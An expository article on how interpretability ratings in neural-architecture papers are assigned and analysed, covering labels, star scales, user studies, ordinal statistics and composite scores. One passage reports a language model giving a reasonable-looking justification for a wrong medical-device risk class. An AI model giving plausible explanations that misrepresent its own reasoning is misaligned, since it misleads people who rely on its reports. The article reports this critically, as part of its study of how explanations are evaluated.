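# Interpretability scores in neural architecture papers: how 1–5 ratings are produced and whether they measure anything

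## What does an interpretability score claim to measure?

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training on example data. Its architecture is the design of its components and how they connect, which is chosen before training. Researchers who propose a new architecture usually compare it with older ones in a results table. Most columns show things a computer can count or time, such as accuracy and speed. Some papers also include a column of 1–5 scores for interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it gave an output.

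| Architecture | Accuracy (%) | Latency (ms) | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 90.6 | 11 | 2/5 |
| New architecture | 91.2 | 14 | 4/5 |

Another team needs the test items, the scoring rule, the training recipe and the number of training runs to reproduce the 91.2. The number of runs matters because runs that start from different random numbers ("seeds") produce slightly different models. To reproduce the 14 milliseconds, the team needs the device, the software and the size of the input. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) scored several architectures with a public evaluation program on 59,875 sentence pairs and trained each of the four main ones with ten seeds. The accuracies all fell between 62.4 and 63.1 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals, so a lead of half a point in a single run would have meant very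 little. They timed the models on the same device and treated the timings as evidence about that set-up only.

A second team can reproduce an interpretability score of 4 out of 5 only if they know who the rater was, what the rater looked at, and what would have earned a 3.

Measuring accuracy and latency involves choices too. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, note that even measuring a person's height requires decisions about shoes and hair. But they distinguish height, which a ruler measures directly, from socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe and which researchers infer from data such as income, education and occupation. Interpretability is much more like socioeconomic status than height. Social scientists call such an unobservable quantity a construct, and the procedure that turns it into numbers its operationalization.

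### Four things the number may describe

The heading "Interpretability" doesn't specify whether the rater scored the architecture as a design, one trained model, the explanation of one prediction, or one unit (a neuron or learned feature). A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

In an ordinary network, the connections carry plain weights and the nodes apply a fixed curve. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), every connection has its own learned curve, and a node only adds up the results: $y = \psi_1(v_1) + \dots + \psi_d(v_d)$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, credits KANs with a more interpretable structure because anyone can plot a single $\psi$. That credit is for the design, before any training. Alves and Vicente examined a trained KAN, a small language model of about 10 million parameters, and could reconstruct all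 884,736 curves in its feed-forward layers. About 87.8 percent were clearly not straight lines, and only 0.4 percent were effectively inactive. Deleting the least active fifth to quarter barely hurt the model but still left more than 600,000. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the original curves would need about 2,460 hours, and would then have to work out how they combine. Alves and Vicente claim only that KANs are a practical tool for auditing such curves. A rater might well give KANs a 4 based on the formula, but might give this particular model a 1 if they had to explain it.

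A trained model can also be easy to follow as a whole while its parts are hard to explain. A person can work through a linear model with six inputs by hand in a minute, but if the inputs are heavily engineered quantities, no single weight has a plain meaning. Weights on familiar inputs can be hard to interpret too. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

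An explanation of a single prediction can help a user without showing what the network does inside. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a user study of a program that drives a simulated racing car. One group of 25 people saw the program as a black box, and another 25 saw prototypes, which are example situations that stand for each of its actions. The prototypes helped people anticipate failures but did not raise their confidence overall. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each prototype represented the decision. This rating concerns how well an example matches an action, so it can be high even if nobody has examined the network's inner computation.

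A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Another language model writes a description of each feature, and an autointerpretability score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for trained language models and for copies whose parameters they had replaced with random noise. In many settings the scores were similar, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. The random copies' features scored well even though the copies had learned nothing from text and so contained no learned computation to understand, perhaps partly because many of those features respond to one particular word or word fragment,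 which makes them easy to describe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model, and the interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

### How the model works, and what it can tell

Even after a paper has named the object, "understand" can mean different things. Lipton divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from the trained model.

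Transparency comes at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, such as whether training can be proven to always reach a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, heat-maps over the input, and similar past cases. They need not reveal how the model works, and Lipton remarks that humans are interpretable only in this sense.

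An interpretability score can depend on which definition of interpretability the rater uses. A very deep decision tree, for example, sorts each case through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A person can read the path behind any single prediction, but the whole tree may have far too many branches to hold in mind, and Lipton argues that such a tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human understands, and they accept deep trees as interpretable. They also accept the source code of the Linux operating system, while granting that it might overwhelm a developer. A careful rater could give the tree a 5 under their definition, or a 2 for simulatability (how easily a person can hold the whole model in mind), without making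 a mistake in either case. Lipton therefore recommends that any claim about interpretability fix a specific definition.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They sorted the methods by Lipton's three levels but did not rank them by interpretability, which they said is not directly comparable across different kinds of model. Instead, they used structural stand-ins, such as the size of a tree, and compared the methods mainly on predictive performance. A reader choosing between models hardly needs a score at the extremes, since a six-input linear model is obviously easier to interpret than a large language model. In the middle of the scale, where a score might help, it depends mostly on how interpretability is defined.

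### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort tests of interpretability by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the experimenter checks whether the explanations lead them to catch more errors. A good baseline is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

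Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of inputs a model uses, without testing people. This method is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks understanding.

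Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They accepted a person's first impression as a reasonable first test, but objected that it leaves hard comparisons unanswered, such as how a model that uses few features compares with one that uses few prototypes. A 1–5 column that rates different architectures makes that sort of comparison. If a rating comes from the designers' impression of their own design, it rests on neither participants nor a formal proxy, so it reaches none of the three levels.

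### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

People can also find a wrong explanation satisfying. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A text generator that learns from human-written justifications will tend to produce plausible ones, but they may not match what the model did.

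Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would be a false account of the model. So neither usefulness to people nor a high rating proves that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness, since a person who could check the explanation against the model would not have needed it.

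That last argument seems too strong for very small models, where a person can do the check by hand. Researchers disagree about designs presented as transparent. Billa and colleagues hold that intrinsically interpretable models guarantee an exact account of their own logic. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. They cite attention, a component that weights parts of the input, which researchers regarded as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. The KAN language model shows that both sides can have a point. Its curves are exactly what the network computes, so each one is faithful, but there are too many for anyone to take in.

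### The terms of measurement

A rating scale is an ordered set of answers from which a rater picks one. An anchor is the written description of what a point on the scale means. Without anchors, each rater has to decide what "4/5" means. The wording of anchors also matters. In the pilot for a questionnaire about neighbourhoods, *Reliable and valid NEWS for Chinese seniors*, dropping the word "somewhat" from the answer labels cut the average spread of the answers from 0.92 to 0.67 points on a four-point scale.

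A Likert item is one statement with graded answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) stress that a true Likert scale adds up several related items, because the errors in single answers tend to average out and one item often captures only one side of a complex attitude. They recommend at least four items for attributes such as trust, but an interpretability column with one rating per architecture has only one. The ratings are also ordinal, so a 4 ranks above a 3, but the step between them need not equal the step from 1 to 2.

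Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings, by the same or other raters, agree. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Ten raters who all reward a short formula could likewise agree on a 4 for the KAN, even if none of them could predict what the trained model will do.

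*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an argument-based account in which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the instrument. For example, a faulty scale can still show correctly whether its owner has gained or lost weight since last week. Similarly, a 4 for interpretability may be valid as a record of what the designers think of their architecture but not as a measure of what anyone else will understand.

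Blinding means hiding from raters which architecture or method produced an item, so that its reputation or their hopes for it don't affect the score. *ProtoSSL* (2026) describes a blinded study in which seven final-year medical students judged example heart recordings that two models offered as explanations. The researchers used only cases that both models had classified correctly, so that differences in accuracy would not affect the ratings. They also insist on measuring, for each model, whether people see the similarity it relies on, rather than assuming from its design that they do.

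Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's inner workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The "4" in the invented table would have to meet the same standards to be a measurement rather than an opinion in numerical form. Other raters with the same material would have to arrive at about the same number. People would have to understand an architecture rated 4 better than one rated 2, and the difference would have to show in what they can do. Some possible finding would also have to oblige the designers to change the 4 to a 2.

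## How are the scores produced, and who assigns them?

An interpretability score can be a word an author put in a comparison table, a number of stars awarded against written criteria, or a summary of answers from specialists or recruited participants. The printed column may look much the same however the scores were produced. Five papers from 2025 used these different methods and disclose enough to show how far each score can be relied on.

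### Low, Medium and High

The quickest way to rate interpretability is to assign a label. Kiruluta (2025), in *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents*, proposes a hybrid of a large language model and decision trees. The language model interprets text and makes plans, while the trees apply explicit rules and return the path of rules behind each result. A controller decides which component to call and logs every step. In a comparison table, Kiruluta labels the interpretability of a language model alone "Low", of decision trees alone "High", and of the hybrid "High". The paper neither defines these labels nor mentions raters, so they are presumably Kiruluta's own judgement.

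The hybrid's label is debatable because the hybrid includes the component that got a "Low" by itself. In Kiruluta's medical example, the language model reads a doctor's notes, summarizes the symptoms and prepares the input for the tree. A clinician could follow the tree's rules from those symptoms to a risk category, but couldn't follow how the language model arrived at the symptoms. A rater could choose "High" for the logged rules or "Medium" for the whole system. Kiruluta also mentions user studies in which rule traces raised perceived trustworthiness by 22 percent and debugging took 35 percent less time. These results could support the label, but Kiruluta marks them "not shown" and doesn't describe the number of participants, the task or the questionnaire.

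Labels can also come with criteria. In *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) rated eight existing ways of combining neural networks with explicit rules. They split interpretability into three parts: how visible the model's inner workings are, how well it justifies its outputs, and whether someone can reconstruct the steps behind a result. They based the ratings on published studies, benchmark results and their own analysis of each design. They rated an architecture "High" for exceptional performance across multiple studies, "Medium" for satisfactory performance with notable limitations, and "Low" for significant weaknesses.

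This is more informative than a bare label, but the same wording is used for interpretability, scalability and five other criteria. It doesn't specify how clear the inner workings must be to count as "High". The evidence is also uneven, since Bougzime and colleagues list 25 works for one type of architecture and only two each for two others. They don't say how many of the four authors did the rating, or whether they did it separately. Most of the architectures got high marks for interpretability, so the labels barely distinguish them.

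The two papers also give conflicting assessments of large language models. Bougzime and colleagues praise the interpretability of the type they rate best overall. That type includes DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral 8x7B, which are language models built from many specialized sub-networks. Kiruluta gives language models a "Low".

### Stars and written criteria

Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, gave twelve kinds of model one to five stars each for accuracy, interpretability and the amount of computation required. They compared existing models, so they had no architecture of their own to favour. The models sorted medical devices into three risk classes, using descriptions from a Chinese government register. Han and colleagues used 42,000 descriptions for most of the models, and tried two language models on 1,000 descriptions without training them for the task. They describe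 the interpretability scores as subjective, but don't say who awarded them or how many people took part.

They did publish their criteria. For interpretability, the anchors amount to this:

- One star: the model is a "black box", and nobody can determine which words or other input features led to the decision.
- Two or three stars: a person can identify which features, words or sentences affected the decision, but may not see the full process.
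- Four or five stars: the model is fully transparent, and a person can clearly identify which features or words caused the result.

Han and colleagues deserve credit for providing criteria that let readers check the star ratings, which they can't do with Kiruluta's labels.

The scale has five stars but only three descriptions, so it doesn't distinguish a 2 from a 3 or a 4 from a 5. Han and colleagues gave only 1s, 3s and 5s for interpretability, so they were in effect using a three-point scale.

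The accuracy and cost columns have numerical criteria, but some of the star ratings don't follow them. An accuracy between 0.6 and 0.8 should earn two or three stars, yet two of the neural networks scored 0.755 and 0.738 and have four each. In the cost column, more stars mean a slower model, and a time between 0.01 and 1 second should earn two or three. One language model took 0.49 seconds and has five. Readers can catch these slips because the measured values appear elsewhere in the paper. The interpretability column has no measured values, so readers can only check whether the stars fit what Han and colleagues write about the same models.

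| Model | Accuracy | Interpretability stars | What Han and colleagues write about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | Not measured | 5 | Follows predefined logic |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 3 | Gives stable, coherent explanations by design |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 1 | Strongly interpretable with an added tool |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 1 | Strongly interpretable with an added tool |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 0.88 | 3 | A black box that needs an added tool |
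| Two language models | 0.46 | 5 | Readable explanations, opaque behaviour |

The rule-based system has five stars in all three columns, although the results include no such system. Its five stars for cost put it among the slowest models, but the comment in the same row recommends it when it is essential to use little computation.

Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. Han and colleagues explained the models' predictions with TreeSHAP, which calculates how much each input contributed to a tree-based model's output. They report that it gave "highly stable and faithful explanations" for XGBoost. A one-star rating, however, is for models where nobody can tell which input features led to the decision.

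There is a good argument for giving XGBoost one star with these inputs. Another language model had first turned each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so XGBoost never received the words and TreeSHAP could attribute its predictions only to those numbers. Telling a regulator that the 412th number pushed a device into the highest risk class explains nothing useful. Han and colleagues make this point themselves. XGBoost with a dozen named device properties as inputs might deserve three or four stars. If so, the single star rates the whole set-up, including the choice of inputs, and doesn't necessarily apply to XGBoost in general.

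The CNN, which scans its input for local patterns, has three stars. The paper describes its input in one place as the same kind of 768-number list that XGBoost receives, and in another as the text itself. If it received the list, the argument against XGBoost applies to it too. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, also has three stars, but Han and colleagues class it as interpretable by design and the CNN as a black box that needs a separate explanation tool.

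The five stars given to language models are the hardest rating to defend. Han and colleagues justify the rating by saying that these models write readable explanations. But they also call the models' behaviour opaque, and they show a case in which a language model put a device from the highest risk class into the middle one and gave a reasonable-looking justification. They warn that such text can increase trust while introducing hidden errors. The anchor for five stars requires a fully transparent decision process, which is a matter of faithfulness, but Han and colleagues seem to have rated plausibility.

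A likely cause of these mismatches is that "interpretability" changed meaning from row to row. For XGBoost it meant whether a regulator could read an explanation tool's output, and for the language models it meant whether they wrote fluent reasons. Self-interest is a less likely cause, since Han and colleagues had no architecture of their own to promote.

### Eight experts played by GPT-4

Han and colleagues followed the comparison with what they call expert validation. They gave the language model GPT-4 eight roles, including a regulatory specialist, a quality officer, a clinical expert and the head of a start-up company, and told each simulated expert to answer from its "real-world experience". A moderator led them through five rounds of questions about accuracy, interpretability and cost, and two researchers sorted the transcript into themes.

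Han and colleagues showed every simulated expert the scores before the discussion of trade-offs. The simulated experts then criticized XGBoost as opaque and praised logistic regression as transparent, which the researchers took as support for their results. But any participant, human or simulated, who has just seen one star beside XGBoost is likely to call it opaque whether or not that rating is right. All eight simulated experts were also the same model given different instructions, so even if a language model can rate interpretability, their agreement counts for less than that of eight separately trained people.

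A better check would have hidden the star ratings from the raters, given them the explanations and the written criteria, and asked for new ratings. Han and colleagues recommend that human regulatory professionals validate explanations in future work.

### Seven radiologists

Specialists can say whether an explanation would help them in their own work. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists about a new architecture that detects distal myopathy, a group of muscle diseases, in MRI scans. One of its networks processes the whole image, another focuses on small patches, and an attention gate combines the two. It also produces a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that supposedly mattered most for the prediction. The architecture classified about 95 percent of the scans correctly.

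Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience marked the diseased areas on five scans, commented on the saliency maps for the same scans, and filled in a questionnaire with seven statements, such as "The interpretation had sufficient details." Finally, each chose one of five statements about trust, ranging from "I distrust the model" to "I trust the model".

Five of the seven radiologists chose outright distrust, and the other two chose a tendency to distrust. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Some said the maps were too generic or highlighted areas outside the region of interest, although a few found individual maps fairly useful.

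Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also tested the maps without human raters. They blurred each image step by step, starting with the regions that the map ranked either highest or lowest. If a map is faithful, blurring the highest-ranked regions first should worsen the prediction much more. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average difference was only 0.002. Either the maps marked the wrong regions, or the test is not sensitive enough for a model whose predictions hardly change with blurring. Either way, the result gives no reason to reject the radiologists' judgments.

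The trust result is based on only seven answers, and the radiologists may have been judging the five maps rather than the architecture. Trust also differs from understanding, since a person can distrust a model because they understand it well.

The radiologists also saw only one kind of map, from the configuration that scored best when Abbaspour Onari and colleagues compared ten by computer. About 30 percent of the weight in its maps fell inside the areas that a senior radiologist had outlined, compared with 14 percent for the patch network and 9 percent for the whole-image network. The radiologists might have liked the older networks' maps even less, so the study can't show whether people find the new architecture more interpretable. It does show that the best available maps didn't satisfy people who might use them, though authors who looked only at the lead of 30 percent over 14 might well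 have given their architecture a 4 out of 5.

### Fifteen participants and no baseline

Xin, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *I2MoE*, took the remaining route and asked participants to rate a new architecture's explanations. I2MoE handles data of several kinds, such as the poster and the plot summary of a film. For two kinds of data it has four sub-networks, called experts. Two of them specialize in information found only in the poster or only in the text, one in information that both contain, and one in information that emerges only from the combination. Another component gives each expert a weight $w_i$ for the film in question, and the final prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' predictions:

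$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i \hat{y}_i$$

The weights are the explanation. If the poster shows cartoon characters and the model predicts "animation", a high weight for the poster expert seems reasonable.

Fifteen participants each looked at 20 films and judged how reasonable the weights were, which gave 300 ratings. The scale had five labelled points, from "Completely makes sense" down to "Makes no sense at all". The top point received 19.4 percent of the ratings, the next one down received 51.0 percent, and 19.7 percent were neutral. Fewer than one in ten ratings were negative, including 0.7 percent at the bottom point.

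Xin and colleagues report that 70.4 percent of the answers were positive. They also published the questionnaire and the anonymized answers, so other researchers can check the analysis. Their result is much better documented than a label or a star, and it reflects other people's opinions instead of the designers' own.

Xin and colleagues compared I2MoE's predictions with those of seven other methods, including one designed to be interpretable, but they didn't ask participants to rate any baseline. They could have added a simple control by giving all four experts the same weight, or by showing weights from a different film. Many people might say that an even split between poster and text "mostly makes sense". The 70.4 percent approval would mean little if 65 percent had also approved of the control weights, but it would be impressive if only 20 percent had.

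The question measured plausibility, because participants judged whether the weights fitted their own idea of where the useful information was. The weights are faithful in one narrow sense, because the model multiplies by them. However, participants could not check whether the "poster" expert had learned to use information found only in posters.

Counting 300 ratings can also overstate the evidence. Twenty ratings from one person are less informative than one rating from each of twenty people, because someone who rates the first film generously will probably rate the rest generously too. The effective sample size for estimating how people in general would respond is closer to 15 than to 300.

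The two groups saw different kinds of explanation, answered different questions and had different expertise, so the 70.4 percent and the radiologists' unanimous distrust don't show that I2MoE is the more interpretable architecture. A radiologist knows where the disease is and can see that a map has missed it, but a participant looking at film posters has no comparable way to tell when the weights are wrong.

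### How often people do the rating

These human evaluations seem to be exceptions. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers, including preprints, with phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained an expression such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and 16 of those were off topic. Three people scored each remaining paper and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254, included tests of their explanations with people.

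The exact percentage is uncertain because the search missed any user study that wasn't described in the right words in the title or abstract. It would miss both of the human evaluations described above. The abstract of *I2MoE* doesn't mention the 15 participants. The abstract of the muscle disease paper mentions validation with radiologists, but the search required "human" or "user" right before a word like "validation". The 18,254 papers also include some that don't need a user study, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries.

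Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would be only 7 percent. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. The true share depends on which papers one counts, but in all these estimates only a clear minority test with people. Neither count measures how many authors rate their own architectures, because a paper without a human study may contain no interpretability score at all.

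Suh and colleagues found no test of the explanations with people in 46 percent of the 237 relevant papers that did use words such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no such test. Others compared their method's output with labels that people had written earlier.

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers that contain user studies. This is almost five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, which suggests that the search by Suh and colleagues missed many. Even if all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, they would make up only 3.3 percent of them.

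Pičulin and colleagues found serious gaps in most of the studies. Common ones were a missing baseline, no placebo explanations (texts that look like explanations but carry no useful information), and too little detail for anyone to repeat the study. Most studies also poorly reflected real users and applications. The missing baseline in *I2MoE* is therefore a common fault, and using human ratings instead of an author's opinion only partly solves the problem.

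### Five questions for any published score

A reader who meets an interpretability score can work out what it is worth by looking for the answers to five questions.

1. Who gave it? If a paper doesn't name any raters, the safest reading is that the score is the authors' own opinion. If there were participants, their background and their relationship to the authors matter. Suh and colleagues found that many papers with human studies leave this out.

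2. What did the raters look at? The score applies only to the design, model or explanations they saw. It also matters whether they knew which design was the authors' own, and whether they had already seen somebody else's scores.

3. Which question did they answer, and what did the points on the scale mean? "Do you trust the model?" and "Does this make sense?" ask for different things, and neither tests understanding. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies from leading conferences. By their classification, 31 of the papers measured trust and 22 asked people how well they felt they understood. Another 25, with some overlap, tested understanding objectively, for example through forward simulation.

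4. How many people gave ratings, and how many did each person give? Among the 128 papers with human tests that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report the number of participants at all, and several relied on two or three experts.

5. What else did the same people rate, under the same conditions? A claim that one architecture is more interpretable than another needs ratings of both. The comparison must also be a fair one: Suh and colleagues came across studies in which the rival explanation contained grammatical errors or logical flaws, so that almost any alternative would have won.

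## Can 1–5 ratings be averaged and combined?

When several people rate two architectures, researchers usually average the ratings and compare the means. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. On the star scale that Han and colleagues used, one and two stars have different written descriptions, while four and five stars share one. Han and colleagues also rescaled their stars to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't remove the assumption because it keeps the stars evenly spaced.

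Suppose four people rate two architectures on a 1–5 scale, where the top point means that a person can predict everything the model does. The step from 4 to the top point might be much bigger than the step from 3 to 4, so somebody labels the top point 7 instead of 5.

| Architecture | Ratings | Mean if the top point is 5 | Mean if the top point is 7 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
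| B | 2, 2, 2, top | 2.75 | 3.25 | 2 |

The raters' judgements and the order of the points are the same, but B now has the higher mean. A still has the higher median, the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted.

The share of ratings at or above each point on the scale shows whether a comparison has this problem. If one architecture's share is at least as large as the other's at every point, no relabelling that keeps the points in order can give it the lower mean. If each architecture has the larger share at some point, at least one such relabelling will reverse the means. Here A has the larger share at point 3, by 100 percent to 25 percent, while B has the larger share at the top point, by 25 percent to zero.

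### The dispute over means

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that a statistic suits a scale only if it still holds after any relabelling the scale allows. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies each temperature by one constant and adds another, so a day with the average temperature still has the average temperature. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any relabelling that keeps the order is allowed. The item at the median stays at the median, but the item at the mean may not stay at the mean. Stevens didn't want to ban means of ordinal data, which he conceded often lead to "fruitful results", but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

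Defenders of averaging argue that the objection to using parametric methods on Likert data is unfounded. They point to studies since the 1930s, which have repeatedly found that such methods, including the t test for comparing two means, give sound results even when samples are small or the data don't follow a bell curve. Some defenders rely instead on totals over many items, which behave more like measurements, but that argument doesn't apply to a single interpretability rating.

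Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, replied with cases in which treating ratings as ordinary numbers produces a difference where none exists, hides a real one, or reverses the order of two groups. Averaging several ordinal items didn't solve the problem. They also searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert", and every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the ratings as ordinary numbers. The slides *Ordinal Models* give the number of articles as 68.

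They recommend an ordered-probit model. It assumes that each rater has an opinion somewhere on a continuous line, and that thresholds cut the line into the five answers. If opinions follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the chance of a rating of $k$ or lower is

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\tau_k$ is the threshold above answer $k$, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

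In this model, average ratings can reverse the order of two architectures even when the thresholds are evenly spaced. Suppose the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, opinions of architecture A have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and opinions of B have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. B has the higher mean opinion, but its average rating is about 4.2, against 4.5 for A, because raters who think B is extraordinary can give it only a 5, while those who dislike it can go down to 1. In an example with star ratings for two films, Liddell and Kruschke found that the t test and the ordered-probit model strongly favoured different films, and that the ordered-probit model fitted the ratings much better.

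The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) separates Stevens's concern about what the numbers represent from the statistical assumptions of a test, which rarely include the type of scale. A t test can reliably assess the difference between two average labels even if those labels misrepresent how far apart the architectures are. Liddell and Kruschke's examples prove that serious errors are possible, but not that they are frequent. Their alternative also relies on assumptions, including the bell curve. If two architectures differ greatly and their ratings are similarly spread, the means will probably rank them correctly. The means are a poor guide when they differ by only 0.2, or when raters disagree much more about one architecture than the other.

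### Twenty experts and a parameter count

Some researchers go beyond averaging and combine ratings with other quantities. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, wanted to compare models that predict a product's star rating from the text of a review. They asked 20 experts to rate six models for simplicity, transparency and explainability, from 1 (most interpretable) to 5 (least interpretable). Each criterion received a weight of 0.2, and the number of parameters received 0.4. The score for model $m$ is

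$$IS_m = \sum_{c=1}^{3} w_c\,\frac{R_{m,c}}{R_{\max,c}} + w_{\text{parm}}\,\frac{P_m}{P_{\max}}$$

Here $R_{m,c}$ is the experts' average rating of model $m$ on criterion $c$, $P_m$ is the model's number of parameters, and the maxima are the highest values among the models compared. A higher score means a less interpretable model.

The neural network's averages are 4.00, 4.00 and 4.20. The highest averages, 4.60, 4.40 and 4.50, all belong to BERT, a language model with 183.7 million parameters. The neural network has 67,845, so its score should be

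$$0.2\left(\frac{4.00}{4.60}+\frac{4.00}{4.40}+\frac{4.20}{4.50}\right)+0.4\cdot\frac{67{,}845}{183{,}700{,}000}\approx 0.54$$

Atrey and colleagues print 0.57. Three other scores are also slightly higher than the formula and the printed averages give.

| Model | Printed score | Recomputed | Recomputed without BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER (rules and a word list) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
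| Naive Bayes | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| BERT | 1.00 | 1.00 | (removed) |

These slips don't change the order, but a more serious problem is that each score depends on which other models are in the comparison. As the last column shows, removing BERT gives the neural network the highest value on every term and raises its score from 0.54 to 1.00, even though neither the network nor the experts' opinion of it has changed. A score of 0.54 therefore has no meaning outside this set of six models and can't be compared with a score from another paper.

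BERT also makes the parameter term, which carries 40 percent of the weight, almost useless for comparing the other models. The neural network has about 4,500 times as many parameters as naive Bayes, which has 15, but this adds only 0.00015 to its score.

The smaller parameter counts are doubtful as well. The neural network has hidden layers of 512 and 128 nodes and five outputs, so it would have exactly 67,845 parameters if it had only two inputs. But a model that represents reviews as word counts has one input for each word in its vocabulary. With 5,000 words, the network would have about 2.6 million parameters. The difference would hardly affect its score in a comparison with BERT, but it would matter in a comparison of smaller models.

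The ranking of the six models is much more robust than their scores. Apart from one tie between VADER and logistic regression, the models rank in the same order on all three criteria and on the number of parameters. Any positive weights would give this order, so the weights and decimals add nothing to the ranking.

### What a sum of parts assumes

The weights and decimals start to matter when Atrey and colleagues combine models. Most of their models first need an embedding of the text. Atrey and colleagues gave scores of 0.25 to CountVectorizer, which counts words, 0.50 to TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words found in many texts, and 0.75 to Word2Vec, which represents each word by a learned list of numbers. They based these scores on common perceptions in the field, without using the formula or having the 20 experts rate the embeddings.

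A model's Composite Interpretability score is the sum of its parts' scores. A logistic regression that uses TF-IDF and BERT's prediction as inputs gets 0.50 + 1.00 + 0.22 = 1.72. Adding the scores assumes that 0.25 represents the same loss of interpretability in an embedding as in a classifier, and that parts do not make each other easier or harder to understand. It also assumes that every added part makes the whole less interpretable, although a part that turns obscure numbers into named quantities could make it more interpretable.

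Some results are hard to believe. Naive Bayes with Word2Vec scores 1.10, so it counts as less interpretable than BERT alone at 1.00. BERT also turns words into learned lists of numbers, but nothing is added to its score for that step. A neural network on word counts (0.82) also counts as more interpretable than a logistic regression on Word2Vec (0.97). If the embedding scores were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, which are in the same order and just as defensible, that ranking would reverse, with the neural network at 0.67 and the logistic regression at 0.52.

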